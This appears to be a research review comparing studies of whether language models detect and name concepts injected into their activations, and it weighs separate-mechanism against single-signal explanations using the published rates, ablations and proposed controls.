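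## Are detecting an injected thought and naming it separate mechanisms?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* both conclude that detection and identification have separate mechanisms, but in different senses. In the first paper, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual. The steering itself leads the model to the correct name, because a model steered towards "bread" tends to talk about bread. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that detection and identification depend on largely different circuits in different layers.

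The alternative to separate mechanisms is the two-threshold account, in which a single signal must be stronger for the model to name an injected thought than to detect it. Under either account, the last steps in producing "yes" and producing "bread" must differ, so the dispute is over whether the two answers rest on different evidence.

### Why so many wrong guesses are "apple"

Qwen3-235B gave 4,733 wrong names, of which 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong name from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald reason that if the detector had access to the concept, wrong guesses would resemble it. Instead, the models defaulted to common, pleasant and concrete words. Even without the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale).

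The two-threshold account predicts much the same. When the signal lies between the thresholds, the model has to guess the name, and its guess will reflect the words it tends to produce anyway. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. The model's usual word preferences cannot be the full explanation, because Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same request. Qwen also never gave "apple" more than 0.014% at any layer on the experiment's prompt without an injection. Gemma 3 27B has a similar habit of reliably claiming to detect "apples" when the prompt labels the test "Trial 30".

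The grading also left few wrong guesses that could have shown partial knowledge. The grader had instructions to be very lenient and to count any concept from the same area of meaning as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning". Only clearly unrelated guesses counted as wrong, so the wrong guesses would look unrelated even if the model often knew roughly what the concept was. Researchers could avoid this by scoring how similar each guess, right or wrong, is to the injected concept and comparing that with its similarity to another concept from the list.

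### Priming with the concept's name

Lederman and Mahowald next replaced the model's "Ok." in the prompt with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." Neither model reported a thought when nothing was injected. When the concept was injected, the new prompt raised naming by more percentage points than detection at every layer. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the two mechanisms are separate.

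For injections at layer 40 of Llama, priming raised detection from 28.7% to 36.5% and naming from 8.1% to 17.4%. Converted to z-scores, detection rose by 0.22 and naming by 0.46, whereas two fixed thresholds with constant noise would give equal gains. Unequal scaling alone therefore does not explain why naming gained more.

A single variable could still explain it if the relation between the two outcomes takes some other rising form. Adding the results for layer 30 gives four conditions for a small state-trace plot:

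| Injection layer | Prompt | Thought reported | Concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ordinary | 28.7% | 8.1% |
| 30 | Ordinary | 31.7% | 12.9% |
| 40 | Primed | 36.5% | 17.4% |
| 30 | Primed | 37.9% | 19.7% |

Both columns rise at every step, so a single rising curve fits all four points. Moving the injection from layer 40 to layer 30 without priming also raised naming more than detection on the normal scale (by 0.27 versus 0.09), so naming seems to be more sensitive than detection in this range, whichever condition changes. This would happen if the spread of signal strengths grew by about half from the top row to the bottom row. Four points are a weak test, but they don't support adding a second variable.

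Even a clear departure from the curve would have been hard to interpret, because a word that has already appeared in a conversation is more likely to appear again. Priming can therefore make the model more likely to name "bread" even if it gets no more information from the injection. The absence of false reports doesn't rule this out, because the model never goes on to name a thought when it reports not detecting one. The missing control is to prime the model, inject nothing, and have it complete the sentence "The thought is about". The rate at which it gives the primed word would show how much of the gain in naming comes from repetition.

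### Steering that ends before the answer

Lederman and Mahowald also tried switching the vector off at the end of the prompt, instead of leaving it on while the model answered. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed at any layer, and the difference was not significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75. But for injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. They conclude that the model settles on a name only after it detects the thought, with the help of continued steering.

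For injections at layers 20 to 40, ending the steering made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. This range includes layers 20 to 35, where Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than another model's at the higher strengths. Detection and naming therefore seem separate mainly at layers where a bias towards "yes" is a more plausible explanation for the reports. Where the reports are more credible, the stored activations of the prompt seem to be enough for both.

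Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at layers 20 to 35, wrong names such as "apple" appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for those at layer 35. A grader reading the answers one word at a time usually found a decision about detection first, then wrong names, then correct ones.

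Detection would come before naming anyway, because the prompt puts the question of whether there is a thought before the question of what it is about. It is more informative that correct names come later than wrong ones. If the strength of a single signal determined both detection and naming, the strongest signals should produce the correct names, and there is no obvious reason for those names to come late. But a model with a default guess will give it early unless some evidence prevents that, which could happen with one signal or two. Longer answers also give a steered model more chances to produce the concept's name. Comparing correct and wrong names in answers of similar length would show how much answer length matters.

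### Naming a thought that the model would have denied

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured naming separately from whether Gemma reports an injected thought. The researchers started Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the name. With this *forced naming*, Gemma named the right concept in 57.7% of trials. In ordinary trials with the same kind of injection, it reported a thought only 39.5% of the time.

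In its original form, the rival explanation predicts the opposite, because naming should need a stronger signal than detection. Some information about the concept must have been available even when Gemma would have denied detecting anything. One could revise the rival explanation by setting the threshold for forced naming below the threshold for detection. But then the usual finding that models detect more thoughts than they name would depend on how the researcher asks.

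A second check is to compare concepts. On the two-threshold account, concepts with stronger signals should be easier to detect and, once detected, easier to name. Gemma's results are in this direction. When it reported a thought, it named the concept correctly 46.9% of the time for rarely detected concepts and 66.1% for those it detected in at least 90% of trials.

However, the difference is much smaller than fixed thresholds would produce. Suppose Gemma detects its best concepts in 95% of trials. It then names them in 0.95 × 66.1% = 63% of all trials, which puts the two thresholds 1.32 standard deviations apart. With the same gap, it would name a concept that it detects in 30% of trials in only 3% of all trials, or 11% of those where it reports an injected thought. The observed rate among trials with a report is 46.9%, so a weak detection signal impairs naming far less than the rival explanation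 requires. This would make sense if the vector directly made the concept's name more likely.

### A state trace of the published results

In both models, moving the injection to a later layer can lower detection while raising naming, so no single rising curve relates the two. In Qwen, detection was highest for injections at layer 30 (53.9%), but naming was highest at layer 70 (13.9%). In Gemma, detection peaked for injections in the middle layers, while forced naming increased towards the late ones.

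The result for Llama is less clear. Detection and naming both peaked at layer 30. Detection was lowest at layer 70 (4.3%) and naming at layer 80 (0.7%). This is technically a crossed pair, but both rates are near zero and the model gave few coherent answers at those layers.

The crossing in Qwen has weaknesses too. The rates exclude incoherent answers, which became much more common for injections around layers 65 to 75, so the result for layer 70 comes from a selected set of trials. Each rate also averages over hundreds of concepts and several steering strengths, and averaging can create a crossed pair. The 53.9% detection rate at layer 30 is also inconsistent with Lederman and Mahowald's priming experiment, where unprimed detection rates for layers 20 to 80 range from 19.0% to 36.6%.

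The ablation experiments on Gemma keep the injection the same and change later parts of the model. The evidence carriers respond to the injection and suppress the gates, which support the default "no".

| Condition | Thought reported | Concept named when forced |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 38.6–39.5% | 57.7% |
| Evidence carriers ablated | 13.8% | 38.3% |
| Gates ablated | 10.1% | 46.2% |

Both ablations reduced detection and naming, but ablating the gates reduced detection more, while ablating the carriers reduced naming more. This is a reversed association, which one variable cannot produce. The evidence for it depends on differences of 3.7 percentage points in detection and 7.9 in naming. Each experiment had 100 concepts with 10 trials each. If all 1,000 trials were independent, these differences would be about 2.6 and 3.6 standard errors. Trials with the same concept tend to have similar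 results, so the difference in detection is less certain than 2.6 standard errors would imply.

### Direct steering as the second variable

The second variable in the ablation results could be a threshold rather than a second introspective mechanism. Restoring the gates makes the model more inclined to say "no", so it needs more evidence before it reports an injected thought. Ablating the carriers removes some of that evidence, including features specific to particular concepts, such as geological terms for granite. A single body of evidence with a movable threshold for "yes" could therefore produce all the results in the table.

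The team also trained a fixed vector that improves Gemma's reports when added on every trial. At the best layer, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and forced naming by 21.9. The vector partly pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" in general, so a lower threshold for reporting a detection could explain much of the difference between the two gains. However, Gemma still made no false reports on the concepts held out from training.

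Direct steering of the output is the more likely second variable for the layer profiles. If a researcher adds a vector for "bread" near the end of the model, most of it is still in the residual stream after the last layer, and it can raise the logit of "bread" without any later computation about the model's own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes this point and concentrates on detection for that reason. Detection needs more layers after the injection. The gates are in layers 45 to 61 of Gemma's 62, so a late injection leaves few layers in which the carriers can suppress them.

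This could create a crossed pair. Suppose the signal has noise of 1, detection requires a signal above 1, and naming requires the signal plus the direct push to exceed 3. An early injection gives an average signal of 2 and no push, so the model detects 84% of thoughts and names 16%. A late injection gives an average signal of 1 and a push of 2, so the model detects 50% and names 50%. Injecting later therefore lowers detection and raises naming, although only one signal carries information about the injection as such.

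To measure how much the vector pushes any answer toward the concept's name, researchers could inject the same vector and ask the model to name any word, without mentioning thoughts. They could then compare the increase in the log-odds of the concept's name with the increase under forced naming. If the two increases are equal for late injections, the rise in naming there reflects the vector's effect on any answer. Researchers could also check this by switching the vector off before the model answers.

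### Reporting where the injection was

Another solution is to ask a question whose answer the vector cannot supply directly. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the altered word's label or "none". A vector for "bread" injected at the sixth word has no particular tendency to raise the logit of that word's label. The researchers scored the logits of the first answer token, so they needed no grader, and the model could not draw on its own earlier text.

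Across digits, letters and number words, in normal and shuffled order, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54.5% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44.3% and Gemma 3 12B in 66.0%. Chance was about 10%. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 89.4%, 62.8% and 87.8% of trials, respectively.

The team then looked for attention heads that affected the answer. They found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers of each model, which affect whether it reports any position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer, which affect which position it reports. (These gate heads are different components from Gemma's gate features.) To test the two sets, they copied head outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one. The table gives the share of answers that named any position:

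| Heads copied from the injected run | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

In a further experiment, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

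On a one-signal account of this task, the model weighs the evidence for each of the ten positions, names the position with the most evidence, and answers "none" if that evidence is too weak. Copying the router heads alone should then have produced many reports, because those heads carry usable information about the position. But it changed the report rate by only a few points. This is better evidence for different components than the studies of naming, and direct steering does not easily explain it.

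The separation is incomplete, since adding the router heads to the gate heads raised the rate of reports by 6 to 19 points. The search method also favoured a clean division. Zou and colleagues fixed the router heads' attention on the correct position while selecting the gate heads that start a report, so they chose heads for their effect on whether the model answered, not on which position it picked. These gate heads might only weaken the default answer of "none".

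The two sets may also share a source. Concepts that the models located more accurately produced stronger responses in the gate heads, mainly because the heads' queries and attention lined up better with the change, and less because the change was larger. In Qwen, for example, the strongest component of the change in the keys was 1.22 times as large for these concepts, but the queries responded to it 1.80 times as strongly. An injection that lines up well with the heads' queries and attention could therefore improve both detection and localisation.

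Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than injecting nothing. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what they injected, not merely to a disturbance, which seems to conflict with content-agnostic detection. But they kept the 300 concepts that the models located best and did not select the random vectors this way. The models could also respond to many different concepts without being able to tell them apart. The researchers asked only where the injection was, so the experiment leaves open whether detecting a concept and naming it use different components.

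### A constant "no" with changing confidence

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used another kind of report. It altered activations in eight open models, for example by zeroing them or adding noise, and asked each model whether its computation had changed, how sure it was, and in which layer the change had occurred. In the largest set of trials, which used two of the models, the yes-or-no answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). The activations did contain the information, since linear probes at layer 16 reached 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B.

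Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed in all 94 altered runs and all 96 unaltered runs with a usable reply. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.620 in altered runs and 0.858 in unaltered ones, and distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647 (interval 0.572 to 0.723). A single graded signal would produce this apparent dissociation between answer and confidence if it was strong enough to lower the model's confidence in "no" but too weak to change the answer. A general loss of confidence would produce it too. Ferrara selected this model because its estimate was the largest of eight, and did not correct for the selection, so the effect may be exaggerated.

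The study could not compare detection with naming. When asked which layer had changed, the models said they could not tell in 967 of 1,184 trials and gave a layer number in only 88. The altered activations also had no concept labels, so there was no correct name to give.

Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, and the resulting model correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs. The alterations used random directions that were absent from its training and did not correspond to any word, so a model can learn to detect a change it has no way to name. The training covered one layer and the first three tokens of the prompt, so it may have created a detector for that particular kind of change, which an ordinary model would not have.
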